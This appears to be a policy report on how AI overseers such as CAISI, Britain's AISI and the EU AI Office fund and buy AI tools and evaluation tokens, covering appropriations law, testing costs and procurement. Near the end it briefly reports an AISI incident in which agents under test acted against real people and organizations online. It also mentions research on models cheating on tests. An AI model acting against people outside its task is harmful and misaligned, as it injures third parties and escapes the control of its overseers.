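Keeping a second supplier ready costs money, as does every other tool the analyst might use. Her center gets that money through the annual budget of its parent, NIST. She can spend it only well over a year after it is requested, and old rules on public spending then limit what she can do with it.

### From request to signature

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists the steps in funding NIST for a fiscal year, such as fiscal 2026, which ran from October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026. NIST sends its request to the Commerce Department, which sends a request to OMB. The president sends a budget to Congress, and the House and Senate appropriations committees each write a bill. The two chambers settle their differences, and the president signs the result. The executive branch then reviews NIST's plan for spending the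 money.

The first two steps come more than a year before the money is due to arrive. NIST's timeline puts both steps for fiscal 2028 in fiscal 2026. On the same calendar, NIST would have requested its fiscal 2026 money around summer 2024. The later congressional dates below come from *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, by the budget tracker fedbudgetguy.

| Step | Date | OpenAI's leading model |
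|---|---|---|
| NIST asks Commerce for the money | About summer 2024 | GPT-4o |
| President's budget goes to Congress | May 2025 | o3 |
| Senate committee approves its bill | July 17, 2025 | o3 |
| House committee approves its bill | September 10, 2025 | GPT-5 |
| Fiscal year begins with no bill | October 1, 2025 | GPT-5 |
| House passes the agreed bill, 397 to 28 | January 8, 2026 | GPT-5.2 |
| President signs it | January 23, 2026 | GPT-5.2 |

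That is about a year and a half, during which OpenAI replaced its leading model at least five times. The president signed the appropriations law 114 days into the fiscal year it was meant to cover. On March 27, nine weeks later, NIST still listed its spending plan as under review. Agencies can usually continue existing work during the review, but they may have to wait to spend money on a new purpose. By late April, OpenAI was offering agencies GPT-5.5.

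A budget request written in the summer of 2024 could not have included tokens for Codex, because OpenAI did not release that coding agent until the following spring. The request did not have to name Codex, though. Congress gives NIST's research programs one large sum, and managers can move small amounts within it, although they must notify Congress of large shifts. The slow budget cycle hardly matters for the $46,200 a year that the analyst's team would spend on agents, which is less than half a percent of the center's $10 million. It matters much more if the center wants $1 million a year for tokens, because another project would have to shrink until new money arrived.

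New money could take about two years to arrive. In mid-2026 NIST was spending its 2026 budget, waiting for Congress to act on 2027 and preparing its request for 2028. If heavy use that fall had convinced the center that it needed the extra $1 million, the department would already have sent off its 2028 request. The next regular opportunity would be the 2029 budget, which starts in October 2028. Congress can add money sooner, but the center can't count on that.

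Agencies can apply to GSA's Technology Modernization Fund outside the annual budget cycle, but the fund is poorly suited to paying for AI tokens. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that both chambers' 2027 bills would give the fund $5 million for the whole government. GSA also prefers agencies to repay the full amount they receive, which suits a project that replaces an expensive old system better than a running cost.

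### Purpose, time and amount

An agency may spend an appropriation only for the purposes Congress set. The law does not have to name each tool, as long as the expense contributes directly to the authorized work, so a model that reads test transcripts fits easily within NIST's research budget. But if the NSA wanted the center's agents to sort its logs, the NSA would normally have to reimburse Commerce, because the work would be for another agency.

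Under the bona fide needs rule, money provided for a fixed period can pay only for genuine needs of that period. Suppose an office with one-year money has $30,000 left in September. It can order a year's subscription that starts right away, because a separate law lets service contracts run for up to 12 months across two fiscal years. But it can't stock up on tokens it doesn't expect to use until spring. Agencies also generally can't pay for a service before they receive it. There are exceptions for commercial purchases, but an office that wants prepaid credits should ask its lawyers first.

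The rule matters less to the center than to other parts of Commerce. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests research money "to remain available until expended", so the money would never expire. The draft bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released in November shows tighter limits elsewhere in Commerce.

| Account | Proposed for 2027 | How long the money lasts |
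|---|---|---|
| NIST research (president's request) | $729.2 million | No limit |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls | $414.2 million | No limit on $94 million; one year for the rest |
| National Telecommunications and Information Administration | $50 million | Two years |
| Census Bureau, current surveys | $321.5 million | One year |

In fiscal 2025 NIST had $51.0 million for AI but obligated (legally committed) only $38.2 million. It kept the remaining $12.8 million, which its AI programs would have lost if the money had expired at the end of the year. It planned to commit $70.0 million in 2026, more than that year's new appropriation of $56.0 million. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so they don't show how much the center itself left unspent. But they suggest that a shortage of money was not the main constraint on the AI programs in 2025. Staffing may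 have been, since the programs had 81 positions but only the equivalent of 67 people working full time.

The Antideficiency Act bars officials from committing the government to spend more than Congress has provided, or to spend money before Congress has provided it. OMB also releases each year's money in portions, often by quarter, and an agency that overspends a portion breaks the same law. The agency must report a violation to the president and Congress, and it can suspend or dismiss the person responsible. A knowing and willful violation is a crime, although prosecutors appear never to have brought a case.

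### Why an open-ended bill is awkward

A private company can leave a payment card on file and let a developer charge for whatever its agents use. If an agency signed that contract, it would be promising to pay a sum that nobody knows, possibly with money that doesn't exist. Contracting officers therefore put a ceiling in the order and set aside enough to cover it. Beyond the ceiling, the vendor works at its own risk. (For the same reason they strike out the common commercial term that makes a customer cover the vendor's legal losses, which have no upper limit either.)

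If an agent runs overnight and spends $300 over the ceiling, the legal consequence depends on whether the account still has money. If it does, the office has made an unauthorized commitment, which a senior official can approve afterwards. If the account is empty, the office has broken the Antideficiency Act. The analyst usually can't tell overnight whether any money is left, and a vendor's usage figures may lag behind what her agents are doing. An automatic cutoff somewhat below the ceiling is therefore sensible, though it leaves a little money unspent.

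A flat price per seat avoids these problems, but the flat-price offers are for chat. The AI that would do the most work for an overseer is therefore the hardest to fit into federal budgeting.

### May an overseer accept free access from a firm it oversees?

Developers could eliminate the center's bill by giving it free tokens and agreeing in writing, beforehand, never to seek payment. The Antideficiency Act says agencies may not accept "voluntary services" except in emergencies that threaten life or property, but Congress was worried about people who work for nothing and then ask to be paid. Government lawyers have long read the ban as leaving room for services provided under such an agreement.

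The rule against augmentation is a bigger obstacle. Congress controls agencies partly by controlling their budgets, so an agency may not add outside money or its equivalent to an appropriation unless a law allows it. If the center accepted $1 million of free tokens for work it would otherwise have paid for, its budget would in effect be $1 million larger than Congress approved.

Some laws do allow agencies to accept free AI access. The commerce secretary can accept gifts of property that help the department's work, though it is debatable whether tokens are property. NIST can also sign cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), in which a federal laboratory and a partner contribute people, services and equipment to joint research. Free access for testing fits a CRADA well because the developer contributes the system being studied.

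Using AI for labor only partly fits the description of joint research. If the center and a developer were jointly studying how models cheat on tests, the center could probably use the developer's model to read transcripts. Using that free access to write a budget memo, or a report on a rival developer, would be hard to describe as joint research. The center's unpublished agreements with developers may or may not cover such uses.

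Free access may be unwise even where it is legal. Suppose one developer supplied tokens worth $500,000 a year, equal to 5% of the center's allocation. The developer could end the arrangement after a critical report without giving a reason, and its rivals would have grounds to question any favorable report. The center could reduce the problem by disclosing the gift, taking similar offers from several developers, and paying for enough capacity to manage without donated tokens. The OneGov offers at less than a dollar are nearly gifts too, but GSA negotiates them for the whole government, so no single office owes the vendor a favor. I expect even disclosed gifts would be indefensible for a bureau that can punish companies, such as the one that runs export controls.

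### Stopgaps and the December deadline

When Congress has not passed an agency's annual funding bill by October 1, it usually passes a continuing resolution (CR), a temporary law that lets the agency keep spending at about the previous year's rate. A CR can also last all year, as the one that funded NIST in 2025 did (Congressional Research Service, 2026). NIST's research programs received $857.2 million that year, the same as in 2024.

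Continuing resolutions (CRs) normally bar "new starts", meaning projects or activities that had no funding the year before. They also usually limit agencies to the spending needed to keep existing work going. A coding agent probably isn't a new start if the center evaluated models last year and the agent is only a new way to do that work, but a new team would be one. If a purchase falls between these cases, a cautious contracting office has a reason to wait for the full-year bill.

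The rate at which money is released can also limit spending. If the analyst's office released her $46,200 evenly over the year, she would have about $9,100 for the 72 days from October 1 to December 11. That would cover her team's expected use, but it would not be enough if a new model arrived in November and the team needed to use three months' worth of tokens, $11,550, at once.

Trump signed the current continuing resolution (CR) on September 2, according to International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*, and it expires on December 11. By late November the House had passed three of the 12 annual bills and the Senate none. Senate Republicans had published drafts of all 12, but Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) predicted that they would serve only as a basis for negotiation. Democrats take over both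 chambers in January, which gives them a reason to put off the final bills until then.

Another CR therefore looks likely. The White House has asked for one lasting until March 31, with exceptions, or "anomalies", for programs that can't operate on last year's terms. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) lists $2 billion for NASA's Artemis moon program and $5 billion for missile defense among the requested exceptions, but mentions none for AI testing. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that the top Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee prefers a February end date. Some Democrats also want any deal to restrict money for the war with Iran.

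On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step toward a vote on a package that would include a CR (Richman 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Negotiators had not yet settled the text. Two days later, Representative Joe Courtney said the CR would probably run into March (Defense Daily, *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*). At last year's rate, the center would receive about $5 million in the half-year to March 31 and none of the president's requested increase.

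### What a shutdown stops

If a continuing resolution expires and nothing replaces it, agencies without money must shut down most of their work. The lapse that began on October 1, 2025 lasted 43 days. The continuing resolution that ended it gave Congress until January 30 to finish the year's bills, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026). The lapse delayed the second phase of FedRAMP 20x and probably ChatGPT's certification.

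During a funding lapse, officials generally can't sign new orders, so a subscription that comes up for renewal may end. The ban on voluntary services also applies to employees, so the analyst could not volunteer to sort logs at home. A lapse as long as the one in 2025 would outlast the 30-day window for reviewing a new model.

NIST has some protection during a lapse in appropriations, because money that never expires can in principle still pay for work. Its research account began fiscal 2026 with $81.0 million left over. But managers may already have promised that money to particular projects, and an agency can choose to send its staff home anyway.

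Missing the December deadline would cause the third funding lapse of 2026 (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). One of the earlier lapses closed parts of the Department of Homeland Security from February 14 to April 30 (The Rio Times, 2026, *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown*). That lapse did not affect the Commerce Department because Trump had signed its full-year funding bill in January, but the department has no full-year bill now.

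### The center's money

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. NIST lists CAISI's 2026 base as $11 million and the total for all NIST AI work as $56 million. A coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation and others (2026) gives that total as $55 million, so NIST may be counting an extra $1 million in both of its figures.

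| Proposal | Amount a year | Position |
|---|---|---|
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | Before Congress |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Approved by the House science committee in June |
| Amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100 million | Withdrawn |

The request would add 34 positions. NIST would put about $11 million of the increase into rapid testing and $5 million into research and published evaluations. (In June, Gates and Szakal gave the total as $28 million.) NIST expects the center to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it. Both figures now look optimistic, because ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research.

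The increase would come at the expense of other NIST programs. The same request cuts quantum research by $29.5 million and biotechnology by $20.4 million. The House bill gives NIST's research programs $725 million, $119 million less than in 2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That is close to the president's total, so more money for the center would again mean less for other NIST research. The Senate draft provides $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The House total is higher, at about $1.3 billion, but Gates and Szakal show that $275 million of it is for local projects that members of Congress requested. The center accounts for little more than 1% of NIST's research money, so its share is hard to infer from these totals.

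H.R. 9363 would write the center into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). An authorization lets Congress fund a program but provides no money, so the center would still need an appropriation each year. Appropriators often provide less than the authorized amount. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered the $100 million amendment and withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would need. In July he told a hearing that the figure would be closer to $100 million than to $20 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the center could use more money, mainly to recruit specialists who can earn far more in industry.

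Timing will limit what any increase can do in 2027. NIST's request counts 34 new positions as 25 full-time employees, which assumes that the new staff will work for about three-quarters of the year. If Congress doesn't pass a full-year bill until the end of March, only half the fiscal year will be left, and the center will still have to advertise the jobs.

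## How much AI work can an overseer's budget pay for?

CAISSI has to pay its staff out of its $10 million a year before it buys any tokens. It could use tokens to test developers' models or to do its own work. Both uses can now absorb far more money than they could a year ago, because recent models keep making progress on a task long after older ones would have got stuck.

### What a larger test budget reveals

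Most evaluations cap the steps, tokens, time or money an agent may use, and an agent that hits the cap fails the task. These caps had little effect on results when models stopped making progress early. In early 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, checked whether this was still true. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private set of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both gave the agents a way to keep track of earlier work that no longer fitted in the model's memory.

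AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each equal gain cost about twice as much as the one before. Single runs still averaged only about $10 at the 50-million cap, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones.

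AISI then widened the work beyond hacking. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made ten attempts at every task, and in five of them it received automatic feedback on whether its answer was right. The paper also includes earlier results from 71 hacking exercises and from The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Token caps ranged from 5 million to 100 million.

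AISI's *More compute, more capability* converts the hacking results into time horizons. A model's horizon here is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best current models, the estimated horizon rises from about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons is also about 60% steeper at the higher cap. An overseer that tests only at the lower cap could tell ministers that a dangerous capability is further off than it is.

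Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared 78 of its hacking tasks with 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures what agents can do, and recorded the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each. Each doubling of the time a person would need multiplied the tokens by about 1.6 to 2. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

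### Where extra tokens stop helping

Raising the token cap from 16,000 to 10 million added an average of only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that an AI grader scores against doctors' criteria. All six models had levelled off within the usual budget. Two software benchmarks also gained little beyond their usual caps, but those caps were already large. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, going from 16 million tokens to 30 million added 0.3 percentage points. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, gained nearly 12 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens, although the researchers used only 12 problems.

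AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, by running code or trying an attack. An agent can't check a medical answer that way. McFadyen and colleagues add that the grader or their simple agent design might have hidden real gains. When they split the same number of tokens across ten attempts, the success rate on HealthBench rose from 50% to 78%. But that method counts a task as solved if any of the ten answers is good enough, and a person without the grader would not know which answer to use.

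The hacking results also have limits. Agents received confirmation when they succeeded, which a real target might not provide. The March study used too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and the 14-hour figure comes from a curve fitted to those rates. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. But the researchers deliberately kept their agents simple, so a determined attacker with better software might get further with the same number of tokens.

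### The cost of testing a model

Suppose an overseer tests a model on 100 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. At $10 an attempt, the test costs $10,000. Repeats are necessary because a model that succeeds one time in ten has only a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and a 65% chance in ten. AISI's 71 exercises, with five attempts by each of ten models, make 3,550 runs, which would cost about $35,500 at the same average cost per attempt.

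To test a model on week-long tasks, the overseer might allow a billion tokens per attempt. That is 20 times as many tokens, so at the same price per token each attempt would cost $200 and the test would cost $200,000. Testing ten models a year in five fields, such as hacking, biology and chemistry, would cost $10 million, which is CAISSI's whole allocation.

This calculation assumes that every attempt uses all its tokens and that all five fields need equally long tests. It also assumes a price of $0.20 per million tokens, which is $10 divided by 50 million. An average price below GPT-5.4 mini's input price of $0.75 is plausible because developers charge much less for text that an agent rereads. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of agents working to a fixed budget, counted repeated input as costing a tenth as much as new input, and output twice as much. The true price was probably somewhat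 above $0.20, because some of AISI's runs must have ended before 50 million tokens. If the average run used half its allowance, the price was $0.40.

| Assumptions | One model, one field | Ten models, five fields |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million tokens an attempt | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| 1 billion tokens an attempt | $200,000 | $10 million |
| 1 billion, with five attempts per task | $100,000 | $5 million |
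| 1 billion, at $0.40 per million tokens | $400,000 | $20 million |
| 1 billion, at $1 per million tokens | $1 million | $50 million |
| 1 billion for the 8 hardest tasks, 50 million for the rest | $25,200 | $1.3 million |

The last row is the most useful to a small office, which can run every task at 50 million tokens and then spend the larger sum only on the tasks that no attempt has solved. If 30 tasks remained unsolved instead of 8, the yearly total would rise to about $3.4 million. AISI is also trying to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs, which would save more if it worked. Many short attempts are a poor substitute for one long attempt on tasks that need long stretches of work. On the software and mathematics benchmarks, ten short attempts overtook one long attempt only when the total budget was at least 5 million tokens, and on SWE-Bench Pro only above 23 million.

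AI models already use billions of tokens in a single attempt at a task. MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with METR, asks a model to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. It now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days for each attempt, with three attempts at each of 30 tasks. At $0.20 per million tokens, testing one model would cost at most $180,000. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that a single run of one of the largest tasks cost $2,600, so the assumed price seems reasonable for work of this kind.

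That run lasted 19 days. An overseer with more money can run many attempts at once, but it can't make a single long attempt finish much sooner. A 19-day attempt would take up nearly two-thirds of the 30-day window for examining a new US model, leaving too little time to fix a faulty test and repeat the run.

The overseer may not have to pay for any of these tokens. Developers have an interest in being tested, and some already let outsiders test unreleased models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. CAISI's agreements are unpublished, so it is not known who paid for its test tokens. If developers provide tokens free, most of the costs in the table disappear for their models. The center would still have to pay to run models from companies that have signed no agreement, such as DeepSeek, and developers that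 provide free tokens can limit how many it gets.

### The cost of AI labor

The best evidence on heavy use of AI labor comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which valued its median researcher's use of coding agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices. Over 230 working days, that is $552,000 a year. CAISI's $10 million allocation would cover about 18 people at that rate, with nothing left for their salaries. The ordinary federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000, so each person's agents would cost well over twice their salary. An OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, and CAISI's allocation would not cover two people at that rate for a year.

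The analyst's 20-person team expected to use $7,700 of tokens a month at list price. The median OpenAI researcher uses that much in a little over three days.

List prices overstate what OpenAI itself spends, because it runs its own models. An agency pays by the token, but GSA's 50% discount on OpenAI's tokens would let the $10 million cover about 36 people. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines "researcher" as anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build its infrastructure, so the median for those who write code all day may be higher.

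The median daily cost per person is also rising too fast to plan around. In mid-August it was just over $600, and at that rate $10 million would have covered about 72 people. By October it had quadrupled. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found the same pace for the company's researchers as a group. An agency that based its budget request on the August figure would have asked for a quarter of what the same way of working cost by October, long before the money arrived.

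It is less clear that an overseer should want to work this way. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. That is strong evidence that the agents are useful there, even though the question was hypothetical and the researchers work for a company that sells agents. But much of the work they give agents is coding and monitoring training runs, and an overseer has less code to write and no training runs to monitor.

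In *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham (2026), a METR researcher, makes a more general case for small budgets. He argues that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all, and that few tasks become possible only with more spending. On that view, an office gets most of the benefit early and little from spending more. OpenAI's spending has grown enormously since he wrote in April, which suggests that the point where more spending stops helping has at least moved. AISI's hacking results also fit his argument badly, since agents kept solving more tasks as the tokens doubled. His argument may fit an overseer's own work better, because a draft memo, like a HealthBench answer and unlike a hacking exercise, has no flag to capture and no test to pass.

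Staff time would also run short. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. An analyst who has to check an agent's findings could not keep up with that much.

### What falling prices change

A fixed level of AI performance gets cheaper quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and found that it had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In an example from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), OpenAI's o3 model answered science questions at a certain standard for 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that standard for a small fraction of a cent per question.

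If that rate held for the work OpenAI's median researcher was doing in October, the $552,000 would fall to about $42,000 in a year, and CAISSI's allocation would cover more than 230 people. That is a best case. The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so they may not predict the price of sorting evaluation logs. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* points out that the calculation also assumes buyers always switch to the cheapest adequate model, which real users don't do. Prices also fall more slowly over time, from 66% a quarter when models first reach a given standard to 32% a quarter two years later.

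Agencies are especially slow to switch AI models. Suppose the price of a suitable model falls 47% each quarter. A team that switches every quarter pays 1.00, 0.53, 0.28 and 0.15 times the starting price, or 1.96 in total. A team that switches once a year pays 4.00 for the same work, about twice as much. But switching every quarter also takes more work, because the team must check each new model before relying on it. If the cheaper model comes from a company without a cleared service, the agency must also complete the security and contract steps before it can save money.

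Testing benefits much less from falling prices. The analyst can have last year's model read her logs at this year's price, but an overseer testing a new model has to pay that model's price. Test tasks also keep getting longer. MirrorCode's budget for medium-sized programs rose from 1 billion tokens per attempt in the original paper to 10 billion on the current leaderboard. That tenfold increase offsets most of a 13-fold fall in price.

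The philosopher Toby Ord has asked whether the cost of running the best agents is rising faster than the length of the tasks they can do. If so, agents would become less competitive with people as they improved. AISI's data are somewhat reassuring, since the tokens needed grew no faster than human working time. But AISI counted only the cheapest successful attempt at each task and left out the cost of failed attempts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues in reply to Ord that any burden may be short-lived, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly.

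That reply gives overseers a reason to test at high budgets now. An attack that costs a criminal $2,000 in tokens this year might cost about $150 next year if prices fall 13-fold. An overseer that capped its tests at $10 would learn of the capability only when many more people could afford to use it. The most useful figure to collect is probably cost per success, Irregular's term for the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. If ten attempts cost $200 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $1,000, which gives officials a rough idea of who could afford the attack.

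### Work the budget does not limit

Much of an overseer's work needs few tokens. Comparing a 90,000-word safety report with a document of the same length means reading about 240,000 tokens. At $10 per million tokens, a high price for input, the comparison costs $2.40, and doing it ten times every working day would cost about $5,500 a year.

Reading test transcripts costs more, but still much less than running the tests. Most of the 50 million tokens in a long run come from the agent rereading its own material, so the transcript is much shorter. If each transcript is a million tokens, 1,000 runs produce a billion tokens of transcripts. At $0.75 per million tokens, three small models could each read all of them once for a total of $2,250, plus the cost of their answers, compared with $10,000 for the runs.

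The table gives the yearly cost of these uses for a 20-person team and for ten models tested in five fields. The $100 a day for coding agents is a guess at the cost of substantial but not extreme use.

| Use | Yearly cost | Share of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chat accounts at $15 a month | $3,600 | Under 0.1% |
| Comparing ten pairs of long documents a day | $5,500 | Under 0.1% |
| Three AI readers for every test transcript | $112,500 | 1% |
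| Coding agents at $100 per person per day | $460,000 | 5% |
| Tests at 50 million tokens an attempt | $500,000 | 5% |
| Tests at 1 billion tokens an attempt | $10 million | 100% |
| Agents at the OpenAI median | $11 million | 110% |

The first five rows add up to about $1.1 million. The center would have to cut something else to pay for them, but the total is comparable to the cost of a few specialists, and free test access would reduce it by nearly half. Only the last two rows cost more than the center could plausibly set aside. Routine billion-token testing would become affordable if developers supplied the tokens or if the center reserved long attempts for its hardest tasks. Working as OpenAI's researchers do would require either a much larger appropriation or a few more years of falling prices.

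## How do overseers in Britain, the European Union and US states get AI tools?

Britain's AISI could come much closer than CAISI to matching the AI use of OpenAI's researchers. Its planned budget is £60 million a year, or about $80 million. About two-thirds of that would pay for 100 people to use as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher does, while CAISI could pay for only 18. AISI has not reported using AI nearly that heavily, but it has published unusually detailed evidence of its staff using models.

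### AISI's money and staff

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its funding as £66 million a year, the figure for the financial year that ended in March 2026. The research spending plan of its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, allots AISI £60 million in each of the next four years "to maintain current operations" (DSIT 2025). In October 2026 the government promised £120 million more, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gives no period for the money. If the government spread it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI would have £100 million a year.

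AISI's managers can plan several years ahead, unlike CAISI's. Parliament still approves the money each year, and DSIT (2026) published its detailed request on May 27, eight weeks into the financial year. But a late vote doesn't close offices, because Parliament approves an advance before each year begins. DSIT can also carry some research money into a later year.

British budgets separate running costs from investment. Research counts as investment, while a subscription for office work is normally a running cost. This year the department moved £21.5 million from its investment budget to its running-cost budget for cloud computing. AISI's allocation is research money, so it should easily cover tokens for an evaluation, but tokens for drafting ministers' briefings might require a similar transfer.

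AISI also has priority on Britain's public AI supercomputers, which are part of a program worth more than £1.5 billion. Its staff can run open-weight models there without sending text to any developer. AISI's Engineering Playbook, published in June 2026, explains how to host the largest of these models on such machines. Open-weight models are somewhat weaker than closed ones. In July, AISI found that recent open-weight models did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, but the gap may be different for reading transcripts.

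AISI says it was designed "like a startup in the government", and the clearest exemption this has brought is on pay. Its job advertisement *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* (2026) places the post outside the government's standard pay framework for digital staff. Offers range from £65,000 to £145,000, and at the top level a technical allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary. The maximum is about $193,000, slightly below the top of the ordinary US federal scale, although London employers generally pay AI specialists less than San Francisco employers do.

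### How a tool reaches AISI's staff

Britain classifies government information as Official, Secret or Top Secret. Official covers nearly everything civil servants handle, and staff mark the more sensitive part Official-Sensitive. A developer's confidential test logs would usually carry that marking, unless national security concerns put them in a higher tier.

Britain stopped accrediting cloud services centrally in 2014 and has no equivalent of FedRAMP for those that hold Official information. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes 14 principles for judging a service, and each department decides whether a supplier meets them well enough for the information involved. A British analyst therefore needs one security decision, while an American analyst needs two. But several departments may assess the same supplier separately, which is the duplication FedRAMP is meant to prevent.

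British departments can order from G-Cloud, a catalogue of cloud services whose suppliers have already accepted standard terms. They can do this without running a new competition, as US agencies can with GSA's schedule. An order commonly takes weeks, while a full competition takes months. Procurement law exempts some research contracts, but an ordinary subscription to a commercial model probably would not qualify.

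Large digital purchases also need approval from the Government Digital Service, and the Treasury must agree to spending that is novel or contentious. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes AISI as a directorate of its department, so these controls should apply to it too. The Government Digital Service belongs to the same department, which may make its approval quicker to get. Buying a few thousand pounds' worth of tokens should not need either approval.

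The bigger difference from Commerce is probably who checks outside services. The American analyst has to rely on her department's central office, while AISI has its own security engineers, and the job advertisement lists assessing outside services among their tasks. It also describes a team that prefers "enablement over gatekeeping" and wants to automate the evidence that auditors ask for. These are the team's hopes, though, and AISI has not said how long its security reviews take.

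The Playbook describes a software layer between researchers and the companies whose models they call. It records the calls and controls their cost, so an overseer can cap spending and find out afterwards who sent what to which company. A US contracting officer would want to be able to do both for an agent that runs overnight.

### AI labor on AISI's own platform

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI staff used several frontier models to look for faults in the platform AISI's researchers work on. They tested a staging copy, which has the same defenses as the live platform but holds no real data. They assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to steal credentials or read other people's files.

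The team tried three methods. The easiest to start was asking a commercial coding agent to review the platform's private source code for security flaws. This produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of the flaws were minor or impossible to exploit, and some reports described deliberate design choices. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports, so this method took the most staff time.

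The other two methods took longer to set up and gave better results. In one, an agent explored the staging copy alone, and in the other, a security researcher steered a coding agent and approved each action. Both found an unknown flaw that let an ordinary user reach other people's data through a five-step chain. AISI's engineers thought routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

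For AISI, this was partly a test of how useful the models are to defenders. But the models also did real work for the office, because the engineers fixed what the models found. The token bill was small enough to pay with a US government charge card. AISI doesn't report how many hours its staff spent or compare the result with a review by people alone, so it's unclear how much labor the models saved. AISI also made the permissions easier to get by using a copy without real data, although someone must have approved letting a commercial agent read the private code.

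### Other British evidence

AISI helped with a larger exercise described in the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Over a month, teams from nine government organizations used frontier models to look for security flaws in code the government had published. They recorded 407 findings, some already known to them, and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 a finding. One team passed each set of code through six AI agents in turn, each checking the previous one's work, and a person then verified the results. The organizers concluded that agents report possible flaws much faster than people can check them.

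The organizers started with public code partly because departments could send it to AI companies "with minimal additional review". A second phase will extend to private code, which outsiders have not been able to inspect.

AISI has also built tools that help staff follow what an agent did during a test, including Inspect Scout and Transect. In a survey of civil servants reported by DSIT (2026), 57% of the department's staff said AI tools saved them an hour or more a week, compared with 27% across the civil service. These figures are staff estimates, and AISI is too small a part of the department to account for much of the difference.

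US export controls can block a foreign overseer's access to American models, a problem CAISI does not have. As written, the June export order on Anthropic's newest models barred AISI's staff because they were foreign nationals. But AISI had access to one of those models, Mythos 5, by late July, when it was testing the model. On July 28, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI itself disabled internal access to the most capable models after agents in one test had acted against real people and organizations online.

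### The European Union

Staff of the EU's AI Office follow the European Commission's rules and use its tools. Commission guidelines from 2023 forbid staff from entering personal data or non-public information into public chatbots. For other work, the Commission has its own assistant, GPT@EC, which it launched in 2024 and offers a choice of models.

These rules have mattered more since August 2, 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). It asked some developers about the safety and security of their models, and sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

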